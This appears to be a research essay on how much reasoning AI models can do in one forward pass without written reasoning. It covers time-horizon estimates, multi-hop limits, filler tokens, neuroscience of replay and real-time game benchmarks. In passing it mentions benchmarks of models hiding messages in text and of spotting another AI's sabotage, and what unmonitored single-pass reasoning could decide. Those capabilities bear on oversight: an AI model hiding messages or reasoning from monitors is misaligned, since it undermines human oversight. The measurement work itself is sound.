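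Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks containing more than 30,000 questions in total. The questions covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and skills such as hiding messages in text. Instructions and output-format restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

Each question also needed a human time, meaning how long a person takes on average with a calculator, pencil and paper. Ward and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on quick questions to near-certain failure on slow ones. It can be written as:

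chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^k)

The no-chain-of-thought time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that a model gets right half the time when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. The number k sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found a doubling time about half as long, 182 days, for models that write out their reasoning on software tasks. The two trends separated after GPT-4, because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

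A second measure of difficulty doesn't use human times. Ward and colleagues had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, attempt each question eight times, and measured difficulty by the length of its shortest successful chain of thought. In a single pass, GPT-5.5 could answer half the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days.

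Ryan Greenblatt, one of the co-authors, had made a similar estimate in December 2025 using only easy mathematics problems. His estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3.5 minutes.

### How far to trust the figure

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Ward and colleagues used recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but they asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate the rest. With only the measured times, the doubling time stayed about the same, but the interval widened to between about half a year and five years.

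The three-minute estimate is very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to the study, gives a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The estimate may be too high because some questions test recall, and a person may spend minutes working out what a model has memorised. But models trained to reason in writing may underperform when forced to answer immediately, so the true figure may be higher.

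The follow-up tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, on 37 of the benchmarks. Ward and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes within three months, though this estimate depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, and few of the 37 contain long tasks, which left almost no data for fitting the curve. The initial fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The analysis then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 human hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

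One reader objected that the data didn't show Astra failing every two-hour task, and that it might well manage about half of those lasting two to four hours. He thought Astra had no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one it would probably be "somewhere north of 8 minutes." His reading seems safer, because the imaginary failures mostly reflect what the analysts already thought plausible, though the UK AI Security Institute separately arrived at 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

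Asking for better than even odds shortens the horizon a great deal. For Astra, with the imaginary tasks included, k is about 0.55. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the task has to be shorter by a factor of:

4^(1 ÷ 0.554) = 12

The 19 minutes become about a minute and a half.

A single horizon also averages over skills that have little in common. These are scores without written reasoning:

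| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's horizon is around 15 to 30 seconds on KenKen alone, but more than an hour on a test of spotting sabotage from a list of another AI's actions. Someone who thinks for three minutes can apply the time to either problem, check the result and start again after a mistake. A model with a three-minute horizon can do none of that in one pass, and whether it gets the answer right depends mainly on whether the problem suits it. The person's three minutes also include reading the question and writing down intermediate results, which can take up a good part of the time on a wordy problem.

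### Where chains of facts break

Questions that link several facts show the limit of depth most directly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often fail a question with two links even when they can answer each half separately. In some of these failures, the model finds the first fact but its higher layers don't use it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), large open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do at most about six simple look-up-and-combine steps at once without written reasoning.

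Rohan Subramani ran an informal test of newer models with questions he had made up himself, so that they were unlikely to be in the training data. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named. Subramani made it harder by describing the city in a more roundabout way each time:

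| How the question identifies the city | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 30% | 100% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, so the gap between 70% and 62% means little, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani put Sol's limit at two or three links and Astra's at four or five when some of the facts are fairly obscure. He thought a person who knew all the facts could answer in under two minutes. On the curve with the 19-minute horizon, Astra should get about 78% of two-minute questions right, but it got 20% on the longest version of this question. This suggests that the number of links matters more here than the time a person takes.

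Astra's design may explain part of its lead. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers more than once before producing each token. In the second round, the early layers can use a fact that the later layers found in the first, which ordinary models can't do within a single pass. Subramani suspects that this is why Astra handles longer chains. He says that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more capable model, and that nobody outside the company has been able to test which explanation is right.

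The depth is still limited. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the longest chain of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and guesses that this means three or four rounds. An experimental model called Huginn has run 64 rounds, so designers could go much deeper. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reused layers add hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. They also take time to run, as ordinary layers do.

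### More room from meaningless tokens

Greenblatt also found that when recent models must answer a problem immediately, they do better if the prompt repeats the problem or adds filler tokens unrelated to it, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Brauer and colleagues report that in Greenblatt's tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on questions with three links from 18% to 34%.

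Earlier models did not benefit from filler unless they were trained to use it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) trained a very small model that solved puzzles perfectly with dots but did badly without them. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven commercial models in early 2025. Repeating the prompt produced a significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a loss in none, but padding it with full stops to the same length did not help. Models read from left to right, so repetition, unlike padding, lets every word in the second copy draw on the whole question.

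Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the filler positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. On questions that required recalling one fact and adding a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, its score rose from 54% to 72%. DeepSeek V3 was also one of the seven models that padding had failed to help, so the benefit probably depends on the task. Filler helped most on problems that break into clear intermediate values.

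Those values can be read from inside the model. When a question asked for the sum of two remembered numbers, the first number appeared early in the row of filler dots and the second later, and the total formed in the last layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, both numbers were usually there but the total was missing. Brauer and colleagues then took the data stored at the dots for one set of equations and inserted it while the model was working on another. The answer to the first set rose from about 236th to 15th among the likely tokens, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

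The filler dots gave the model more places to work in parallel, but filler does not make the chain of steps longer. A dot passes nothing useful back to the early layers, and the intermediate values formed in the same order as they did without filler, from lower to higher layers.

Filler in the prompt therefore adds little time, because the chips process it together with the question. Dots that the model writes take much longer. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, improved from 29% to 39% on the equations after writing 25 dots, but at 20 ms per pass those dots would take half a second, twice a human reaction time.

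### What fits before a person reacts

When a model answers without written reasoning, its answer comes out of the same pass that reads the question. For a short prompt, that pass would take about 13 ms for the largest Llama 3 on the eight-chip machine that Davies and colleagues modelled. If the question and answer have to cross an ocean, the fibre adds about 60 ms:

13 ms of computing + 60 ms of travel = 73 ms

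The answer would arrive 177 ms before the end of the human reaction time. Actual services are slower, probably mostly for reasons other than computing. The fastest Llama service in the previous section took 240 ms to return its first token. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt usually added no measurable delay, but they timed complete requests over the internet, so they could have missed a few milliseconds of extra computing.

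Written reasoning would take much longer. For questions at GPT-5.5's horizon, o3-mini needs 1,500 tokens, which would take two seconds, or eight human reaction times, even at the 750 tokens a second of Sol's fastest service. A larger model might need fewer tokens, but it would have to use fewer than 188 to finish within one reaction time. A model that skips the writing can answer some questions within a quarter of a second that would take a person minutes, with an even chance of being right.

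Multiplying the three-minute horizon by the number of passes that fit into 250 ms would be a mistake, because the horizon describes separate questions, each with a 50% chance of success. About 19 passes of 13 ms fit, so the result would be 57 minutes, more than the 42 minutes that the 10,000-fold estimate allows. If a plan needed 19 such answers in a row, each depending on the one before, and the chances were independent, all of them would be right about once in half a million attempts.

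Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or which of several visible options to take. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term planning.

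## Inventing a plan and retracing a known one

A plan usually takes much longer to find than to follow. Suppose it has six steps with ten options at each, and only one sequence of choices works:

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000 sequences

If nothing shows whether a sequence works until its last step, someone looking for the right one may have to try all million, or about half of them on average. At six steps each, that is up to six million steps. Retracing a known plan or line of reasoning takes only six steps.

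This difference can outweigh a very large advantage in speed. If a person takes one second per step, the full search takes 69 days and retracing the plan takes six seconds. A mind 10,000 times faster would need ten minutes for the search, so a person who knows the plan would finish in a hundredth of that time. In one human reaction time, the fast mind can do as much thinking as a person does in about 42 minutes. That is enough to try 416 sequences, with a chance of about 1 in 2,400 of finding the right one.

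Few real problems give so little help along the way. Clues shorten a search enormously, especially if they come early:

| What the planner knows | Most steps needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the sixth step | 6,000,000 |
| Which seven of the ten options to ignore at each step | 4,374 |
| Whether each step is right as soon as it is taken | 60 |
| The whole plan | 6 |

In the second row, three options remain at each step, which gives 729 possible sequences. The third row is for a planner that can undo a wrong step and try another. Such a planner needs only ten times as many steps to invent a plan as to retrace it.

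### When more workers help

Parallel workers can close much of the gap if each candidate can be tried without the result of another. A thousand workers could try a thousand sequences each and finish in the time of 6,000 steps. With a million workers, the search would take no longer than retracing, though it would use a million times as much work. It would also need a million copies of whatever the plan acts on. A program can make that many copies of a simulated lock, but people trying to open one real lock have to take turns.

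Extra workers do not help when each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a program scrambles a ten-digit number by a complicated fixed rule, scrambles the result in the same way, and continues for a million rounds. A second worker can't start on the second half without the number that the first half produces. If only ten numbers were possible at that point, ten workers could each start from a different one and nine of their results would be discarded, but covering every ten-digit number would take ten billion workers.

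Most planning mixes steps that can be done at the same time with steps that depend on earlier results. A detective can send ten officers to ten addresses at once, but has to hear what they found before deciding whom to question next.

### Slow neurons and stored answers

The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel but little time for steps in a row. In his essay *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky starts from the hundred-step rule and asks how anyone would program a hundred billion processors that ran at only 100 ticks a second. Such a programmer would rely heavily on caching, which means storing the result of a calculation and looking it up the next time. Yudkowsky thinks this comes naturally to networks of neurons, which are good at recognising part of a pattern and completing it. He guesses that most human thinking consists of looking up stored results.

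The argument applies mainly to quick responses. In three minutes of thought, the brain can take 36,000 neural steps of 5 ms each, enough for a good deal of fresh calculation. Even a hundred steps can do more than fetch a stored answer, because so many neurons work in parallel. People recognise an unfamiliar chair at a glance, so they must have stored something more general than a list of chairs.

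Many stored results come from other people. Yudkowsky writes that nobody can think fast enough to work out in one lifetime everything a hunter-gatherer tribe knows, so people repeat conclusions they have never checked. One reader replied that a group could share the checking. If 100 people each rework ten different conclusions, they cover 1,000. If one in 100 of those comes out differently, each person has to learn only ten corrections. Parallel work helps because people can check most of the conclusions separately.

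### Shortening a finished thought

Yudkowsky also tries to shorten his reasoning after he has finished it. *How could I have thought that faster?* (mesaoptimizer, 2024) reproduces a Twitter exchange in which he described the method. When a line of thought seems to have taken a long time, he asks, "How could I have arrived at the same destination by a shorter route?" He works out which steps were necessary and retrains himself to perform only those "over the course of 30 seconds". It isn't clear whether the 30 seconds refers to the retraining or to the shortened thought.

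Yudkowsky has done this since childhood. At mathematics workshops, he says, somebody else usually finds a proof before he does, but he is often the first to simplify one that seems too complicated. Simplifying a proof differs from finding one because the simplifier starts with a proof that works. He acknowledges that the method might work only for him.

Raemon, who designs parts of the discussion site LessWrong, turned the idea into a routine in *The “Think It Faster” Exercise*. After solving a hard problem, a person lists the steps they took, then the fewest steps an imaginary superintelligence could have taken. They add steps to the short list until it no longer seems like magic, and cross out wasted steps on the long one. Then they ask which skills or principles would have led them to the shorter route, and choose a task from the coming week where those might help. Raemon asks how hours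 or days of work could have been done in 15 minutes, though he finds this was only sometimes possible.

In Raemon's main example, he had spent three days designing a glossary editor when a colleague, Oliver Habryka, found a much better layout in 20 minutes. Assuming eight-hour working days, Habryka was 72 times as fast. Raemon concluded that he should have tried the simplest layout first and identified everything the design had to achieve. But Habryka could see the result of three days' work before he began. A documentary editor commented on *The Think It Faster Exercise* that criticising a draft is much easier than creating something from nothing, and that a newcomer looks at it with fresh eyes.

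Several readers doubted that the method speeds up work on new problems. One of them, LGS, commented on mesaoptimizer's post that people naturally look for the key trick after solving a contest problem. LGS would still have to try many different things to solve the same problem again without knowing the solution. In hindsight, people can pick out the one sequence in a million that worked, but that helps only if the same problem returns.

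Another reader, quetzal_rainbow, quoted an example of more useful hindsight. A gambler who loses at roulette learns nothing by wishing he had bet on the winning number, because he had no way to know it. But he could have noticed before betting that players lose money on average. That kind of lesson also rules out options in other problems. Ruling out seven in ten at every step would cut the million sequences to 729.

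In *Which chains-of-thought was that faster than?*, a user called Emrik suggests working in the opposite direction, by asking which other lines of thought a good shortcut could improve just after finding it. Emrik had spent about ten seconds trying to find all the functions with a particular derivative, without making progress. Emrik then took functions already known to have that derivative, followed the steps from function to derivative, and found it easier to reverse them.

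A shorter route can also be less reliable. DPiepgrass, another commenter, worried that shortcuts make it harder to discover mistakes. A step that contributed nothing the first time may catch an error when the route is used again.

The evidence that the exercise works comes mostly from Raemon. After two years, he does a five-minute version about three times a week and finds it most useful when it gives him a specific new habit. He suspects that people who try it at workshops get little lasting benefit. When a reader asked for real-world results, he said some of his new habits were clearly working, but it was hard to tell how much they sped him up. One commenter blamed a similar practice for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that took 18 months to two years to bring under control. Raemon's experience makes it plausible that people can learn to waste less effort, but without a comparison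 group, nobody can separate the effect of the exercise from that of two years of ordinary practice.

### Routes replayed in the brain

Neuroscientists can measure retracing more directly in rats. The hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. When it later rests or sleeps, they sometimes fire again in the same order, which researchers call replay.

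A replay typically lasts 100 to 300 ms, according to Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, and runs about 20 times as fast as the original experience. At that rate, a human reaction time would hold:

0.25 seconds × 20 = 5 seconds of running

Replay can also run backwards, and during the stage of sleep with rapid eye movements it proceeds at a more natural pace.

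The 20-fold figure describes only some of these events. Earlier studies had mostly looked for fast, steady movement along a track and set aside events that did not fit. Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, analysed 25,844 bursts of hippocampal activity from ten rats with a method that could also detect slow movement, pauses and jumps. Only 19% of the bursts they could classify contained fast, continuous movement. The most common type, at 42%, represented slow movement throughout, at speeds similar to the animals' own.

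The slow bursts probably do not rehearse a route. Their median length was 73 ms, and the rats' median running speed was 17 centimetres a second. A burst that replayed movement at that speed would cover just over a centimetre of track. That could be enough to recall a place, but recalling a whole route at that pace would take as long as the original run.

Similar sequences occur in people. Kurth-Nelson, Economides and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans*, recorded the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains during a task that required choosing paths through six pictured objects. While no object was on the screen, the volunteers' brain activity represented about four of them in about 120 ms, in reverse order along permitted paths. Later studies described in *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*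 found intervals of about 40 ms between items. At that pace, six or seven items fit into one human reaction time.

Some replays follow sequences that the animal or person never experienced. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes rats that always ran from the central arm of a maze to the left or right arm. Their place cells sometimes replayed a shortcut straight from left to right. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, volunteers learned a rule for reordering a series of objects, then saw new objects in a scrambled order. While they rested, their brains replayed the new objects in the order the rule implied. Replay can therefore join known pieces into a new sequence, which is a modest form of invention.

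Researchers disagree about how much planning happens at the moment of choice. Rats replay routes while they pause at decision points, which suggests that they are planning. But *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* found no sign that human volunteers represented future outcomes as they chose. After they saw the result, their brains replayed where they had just been, and this replay was associated with more flexible behaviour. Brain recordings can miss weak signals, so the volunteers may still have looked ahead. If they did not, they had done part of the reasoning for each choice after an earlier choice.

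Sleep may also make a practised movement faster. In *Sleep-Dependent Reactivation of Ensembles in Motor Cortex Promotes Skill Consolidation*, Ramanathan, Gulati and Ganguly (2015) recorded brain activity in rats learning a skilled movement with one forelimb. After sleep the rats moved faster and were just as accurate, and the improvement was linked to replay in the brain area that controls movement. Rats with restricted sleep did not show this gain.

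### From counting to remembering

Practice can replace a calculation with a memory. In *Attaining Automaticity in the Visual Numerosity Task is Not Automatic* (Speelman and Muller Townsend, 2015), 18 students saw pictures of 6 to 11 asterisks and pressed a key for the right number as fast as they could. There were only six pictures, and each appeared 50 times. Someone who counts takes longer for each extra asterisk, while someone who recognises the picture and remembers its number should answer all six equally fast.

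Early in the experiment, each extra asterisk added an average of 299 ms. By the end it added 118 ms, so a picture with 11 asterisks took about 0.6 seconds longer than one with six, down from 1.5 seconds. In an earlier study with up to 64 repetitions of each picture, the extra time had disappeared.

The average of 118 ms combines two very different groups. Nine of the 18 students ended at 100 ms or less per asterisk, the threshold for treating the answer as remembered. One of these nine went from 319 ms to 6 ms. A student who didn't reach the threshold started at 448 ms and finished at 450 ms, apparently having counted throughout. The proportion of people who switch from counting to remembering varies between experiments. In *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, all but two participants reached the same threshold, after an average of about seven blocks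 of practice.

Practice can also make people run through the same steps faster. Most researchers believe that adults remember the answers to sums such as 3 + 2. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue that adults may instead count so quickly that they don't notice. When one of the numbers is 1, people take about 28 ms longer to answer each time the other number goes up by one, until it reaches 4. Beyond 4, the times rise much less, and unevenly. Chen and Campbell, who disagree with them, attribute the rise to interference between similar memories.

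At 28 ms a step, a person could make nearly nine counts in a human reaction time, so a quick response does not show whether they counted or remembered the answer. The difference matters for sums they have never seen, which they can solve by fast counting but not from memory.

The results for children are mixed. According to *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains*, the response times of ten-year-olds in one study fitted faster counting better than a shift to memory. A training study, *Neurocognitive modeling of latent memory processes reveals reorganization of hippocampal-cortical circuits*, found that children used memory more often after practice, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The efficiency of their recall improved more, by over one standard deviation.

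### Writing an argument and reading one

Language models show the same difference between working out an argument and retracing it. A model ordinarily needs 1,000 passes to write a 1,000-token argument, but only one to read it.

Reading is faster because the intermediate results are already in the text. Take the argument that Mozart died at 35, that 35 plus 93 is 128, and that 128 is a power of two. A model writing this argument must find 35 before it can do the addition, but a model reading it can check the addition and the power of two at the same time, since 35 and 128 are both given. A large model can check a small model's draft in one pass for the same reason.

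The eight-chip machine modelled by Davies and colleagues, running the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, gives an idea of the difference. It writes 86 tokens a second. When it reads 1,000 tokens at once, arithmetic sets the pace, at two operations per parameter for each token:

Writing: 1,000 tokens ÷ 86 per second = 11.6 seconds

Reading: 2 × 405 billion × 1,000 ÷ (1.8 × 10^16 per second) = 45 ms

Reading is therefore about 260 times as fast. In one human reaction time, the machine could write 21 tokens or read about 5,500.

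The limit on serial steps described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues widens the gap further. By their formula, Google's Gemma 3 model can perform at most about 11,500 simple operations in a row while reading 1,000 tokens, and about 11.5 million while writing them.

A model can follow an argument in one pass only if each step is small enough for its layers to work out, since models often fail when an argument skips several steps. The model may also miss a mistake in an argument it reads. And someone has to write the 1,000 tokens first, so a model that reads its own plan in 45 ms may have spent 11.6 seconds writing it.

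### Chess without search

Chess provides an earlier example of a machine that learned to do without a search. A conventional chess program examines a move, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on through millions of positions. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a network that plays without searching. They used Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, to evaluate about 15 billion combinations of a position and a possible move, allowing 50 ms for each. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations.

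The network scores every legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest score. Each legal move takes one pass through the network, and the passes can run in parallel because none depends on another. In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against other programs. One possible reason is that people tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and may profit from a later mistake.

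The network's quick answers rest on a very long calculation:

15 billion × 0.05 seconds = 750 million seconds, or about 24 years

This work ran on many computers at once, since each judgement was independent of the others. Timing only the finished network leaves this work out.

Most chess games soon reach positions that have never occurred before, so the network can't just be looking positions up. It must have learned something that carries over to new ones. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of what this might be in a different chess network, Leela, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy from Leela's internal numbers during a single pass, in positions where Leela rated one line of play clearly best. Training had apparently built a short search into the network's layers.

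### What a fast answer leaves out

How quickly a response comes does not show when the reasoning behind it was done. A person who gives the right answer in a quarter of a second may have worked it out on the spot, practised it for years or learned it from someone else, and the same is true of a model.

Changing the problem is a better way to find out. In a study published in 1996, Packard and McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same place. After a week, they started the rats from the opposite side. Most went to where the food had been, which meant turning the other way. After another week of training, most rats in the same test made their usual turn and ended up in the wrong arm. The extra practice had replaced knowledge of the place with a stored movement, and the two had produced the same behaviour until the starting point changed.

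A stored plan fails in this way when the situation only looks familiar. The chess network has the same weakness. Its input is the current position without the moves that led to it, so it can't detect that a position has already occurred twice. Either player can claim a draw when the position occurs a third time, and the network can therefore turn a winning game into a draw by repeating a move that was good the first time.

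The stored plan may also have been bad from the start. In *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky recalls a story about a man whose neighbour had told him to remove a chimney by knocking out the fireplace, waiting for the bricks above to drop, knocking those out, and repeating. Years later the man tried it, and it went badly. He said he would probably have seen the problem if he had stopped to question the idea. Yudkowsky suspects the man would have looked at it more critically if he had thought of it himself.

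Noticing that a plan does not fit can also be expensive, because the planner then has to search. In the six-step example, an average search takes about three million steps. If the stored plan works nine times out of ten, and the planner always notices when it has failed, the average cost is:

6 + 0.1 × 3,000,000 = 300,006 steps

The stored plan saves nine-tenths of the work. Nearly all the remaining work comes from the one case in ten where the plan fails, so making the six familiar steps faster would hardly change the average.

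## How models perform when the world does not wait

In most tests of AI models, the problem does not change while the model thinks. A mathematics problem stays the same however long the answer takes, and a faulty program stays the same until the model edits it. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such settings synchronous. A model that needs a minute per move scores as well in them as one that needs a millisecond, as long as both choose the same moves.

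The situation can also change while a model is reasoning, so an action that was right when the model started may be wrong by the time it takes effect. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake. A model chose a left turn that was safe when it started reasoning. The game advances every 667 ms, but the answer took 824 ms. By then the snake had moved down, and the same turn killed it.

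### Four kinds of clock

Researchers measure how much slowness hurts a model's performance by running the same task under different clocks. A live clock runs the task at its natural speed whatever the model is doing. A slowed clock runs it at a fraction of that speed, and a paused clock stops it until the model acts.

A token clock ignores real time and charges the model for what it writes:

delay in game time = tokens written ÷ tokens per second of game time

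At 64 tokens per second, a 320-token answer takes effect five seconds after the picture it responds to. Long reasoning still delays the model's response, but a faster data centre gives it no advantage. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) used an earlier version of this method, in which a game advanced one step each time the model wrote a set number of tokens.

*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared play with the clock running and with it paused in 120 browser games, sorted by what happens to a player who does nothing for a minute. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played the games through a program that turned each response into at most one action, and the model typically took about six seconds to respond.

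| What happens to an idle player | Success, paused | Success, live |
|---|---|---|
| Loses health, a life or the game | 57% | 17% |
| Loses only time | 56% | 38% |
| Nothing | 56% | 61% |

With the clock paused, the model did equally well in all three groups of games. The live clock hurt its performance most in games where standing still is dangerous, and not at all in games that wait for the player. In the dangerous games, pressing keys at random won 10% of the time, not far below the model's 17%.

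### A hundred games at different speeds

For *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI agents build 100 small games that demand quick responses. In one, the player enters an eight-character code by clicking an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating in three dimensions. Its motion is irregular and never repeats, so the player can't plan the clicks in advance, and each click must land where the key is at that moment.

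Separate agents checked the games for shortcuts, such as a brake that stops the moving parts. Every game also came with a program that wins it using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. That program reads the game's internal data, so it proves the game can be won, but not that a player who sees only the screen can win at full speed.

Each game also has a version with the same goal and controls that doesn't require quick responses. In that version of the keyboard game, the keys stay still while the player decides. Models played both versions of each game at the hardest level, seeing only screenshots. They had 100 steps per attempt, and each step could contain several actions.

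| Model | Real-time games | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, higher reasoning effort | 9% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

The two small, open Qwen models failed almost as often on the twins, so something other than speed was limiting them. For Astra and Opus, the need to respond quickly caused most failures.

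Aggarwal and Welleck then slowed the real-time games for Astra without changing anything about the model. They write that current agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. The middle column below uses ten seconds to show how far a game moves on during one response:

| Clock | Game time during a ten-second response | Astra's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 10 seconds | 9% |
| Slowed 4 times | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
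| Slowed 16 times | 0.63 seconds | 48% |
| Slowed 64 times | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused | None | 75% |

Most of the improvement came between 4 and 16 times, as the delay fell from a few seconds to well under one second. At 64 times, Astra would respond within 160 ms of game time, faster than a person reacts to a light, but it still lost 43% of the games.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts, made almost no difference in live play. Changing it from low to the higher setting raised Astra's score from 8% to 9%, a difference of one game. The same change raised the score from 42% to 57% when the games ran 64 times slower, and from 58% to 75% when they paused. Extra reasoning improved Astra's decisions, but in live play it also delayed them. The average attempt lasted 4.3 minutes at the low setting and 7.2 minutes at the higher one.

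For comparison, one of the researchers played 20 of the games live, seeing each for the first time. He won nine, or 45%, and took an average of 2.2 minutes per game. With only 20 games, his true success rate could plausibly be between 26% and 66%. Someone who studies such games may also not be a typical player. Taken at face value, his result implies that Astra does as well as a person only when the world runs about 16 times slower.

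Luna, the weaker model, had problems besides speed. Pausing the games raised its score from 6% to 30% across all five difficulty levels, but most games remained unsolved. In games where players must discover how the controls work, a written explanation of the rules raised its live score from 11% to 16%.

### Letting the model write programs

Aggarwal and Welleck also ran a version in which models could write and run code. The programs could take screenshots and send the same mouse and keyboard actions without waiting for the model's next response. Astra's live score rose from 9% to 31%. Its score on the twins rose only from 66% to 74%, so most of the benefit came from acting between responses. The advantage depended on how well the model could program. With low reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 8% to 14%, and Luna's from 1% to 5%.

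For the rotating keyboard, Astra wrote a script that corrected the picture for the keyboard's tilt, compared it with stored images of the characters, and clicked the right key within 200 ms. In another game, the player has to release a clutch when a turning gear reaches a certain angle. Astra's script followed a mark on the gear, estimated its speed from recent screenshots, and timed the release for when the gear would reach that angle.

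With these scripts, Astra planned in advance and the computer carried out the plan. The same model at the same speed won more than three times as many games this way, so the 9% is partly due to the rule that every action must wait for a new response. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in their 120 games. When GPT-6.1 Sol could start its own programs and sequences of actions, its live success rate rose from 38% to 69%.

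The scripts did not always work. In a game where the player tilts a board to steer a ball, Astra's program found the ball, estimated its speed and guided it from point to point, but still lost. Code also helps less when simple image processing can't pick out what matters on the screen, or when the model can't predict what will happen. Even with code, Astra scored 44 points lower than in the paused games.

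### People and models on the same tasks

In *REALTIME-BENCH*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger group of people. The 50 tasks consist of 20 games and 30 tasks on imitation websites. One task is to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and another is to steer a snake to five apples. Twelve models attempted each task three times with a live clock. Astra did best, with 44% in its best runs, but at high reasoning effort it succeeded in all three trials on only 36% of tasks. It took about four seconds per decision, or 16 human reaction times.

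The 27 human players were recruited online, and five of them tried each task. In the games, they succeeded 72.0% of the time, while the best AI agent managed 31.7%. On the web tasks, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%.

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People acted about 3 to 13 times as often, even though language models write far faster than anyone speaks. The human interval is about three and a half times as long as it takes to react to a simple light, because it includes choosing an action and waiting for the right moment.

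The web result is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agents understood detailed instructions more efficiently, while people needed time to get used to unfamiliar rules. But the participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. The agents also received a labelled list of everything they could click on the screen, and people did not. The 7.3% amounts to 11 successes in 150 attempts, so these tasks probably depend more on following complicated rules than on quick reactions.

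Quick responses alone were not enough either. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a decision model, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text. It answered in 0.47 seconds but succeeded in all three trials on only 8% of tasks. Jev can't read screenshots and attempted only the web tasks. The games it never played seem to count as failures, which is a little unfair, because 8% is four of 50 tasks but not a whole number of the 30 web tasks. Four successes out of 30 would be 13%, still far behind Astra.

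Pan and colleagues compared Jev with GPT-6.1 Sol in six types of game, described in text so that neither model had to interpret pictures. With the clock paused, Sol did better in five of the six. In live play, Sol took about 19 seconds per response and averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while Jev took half a second and averaged 13.5. Jev's speed more than made up for its weaker play, but no model averaged more than 17 points.

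### Charging by the token

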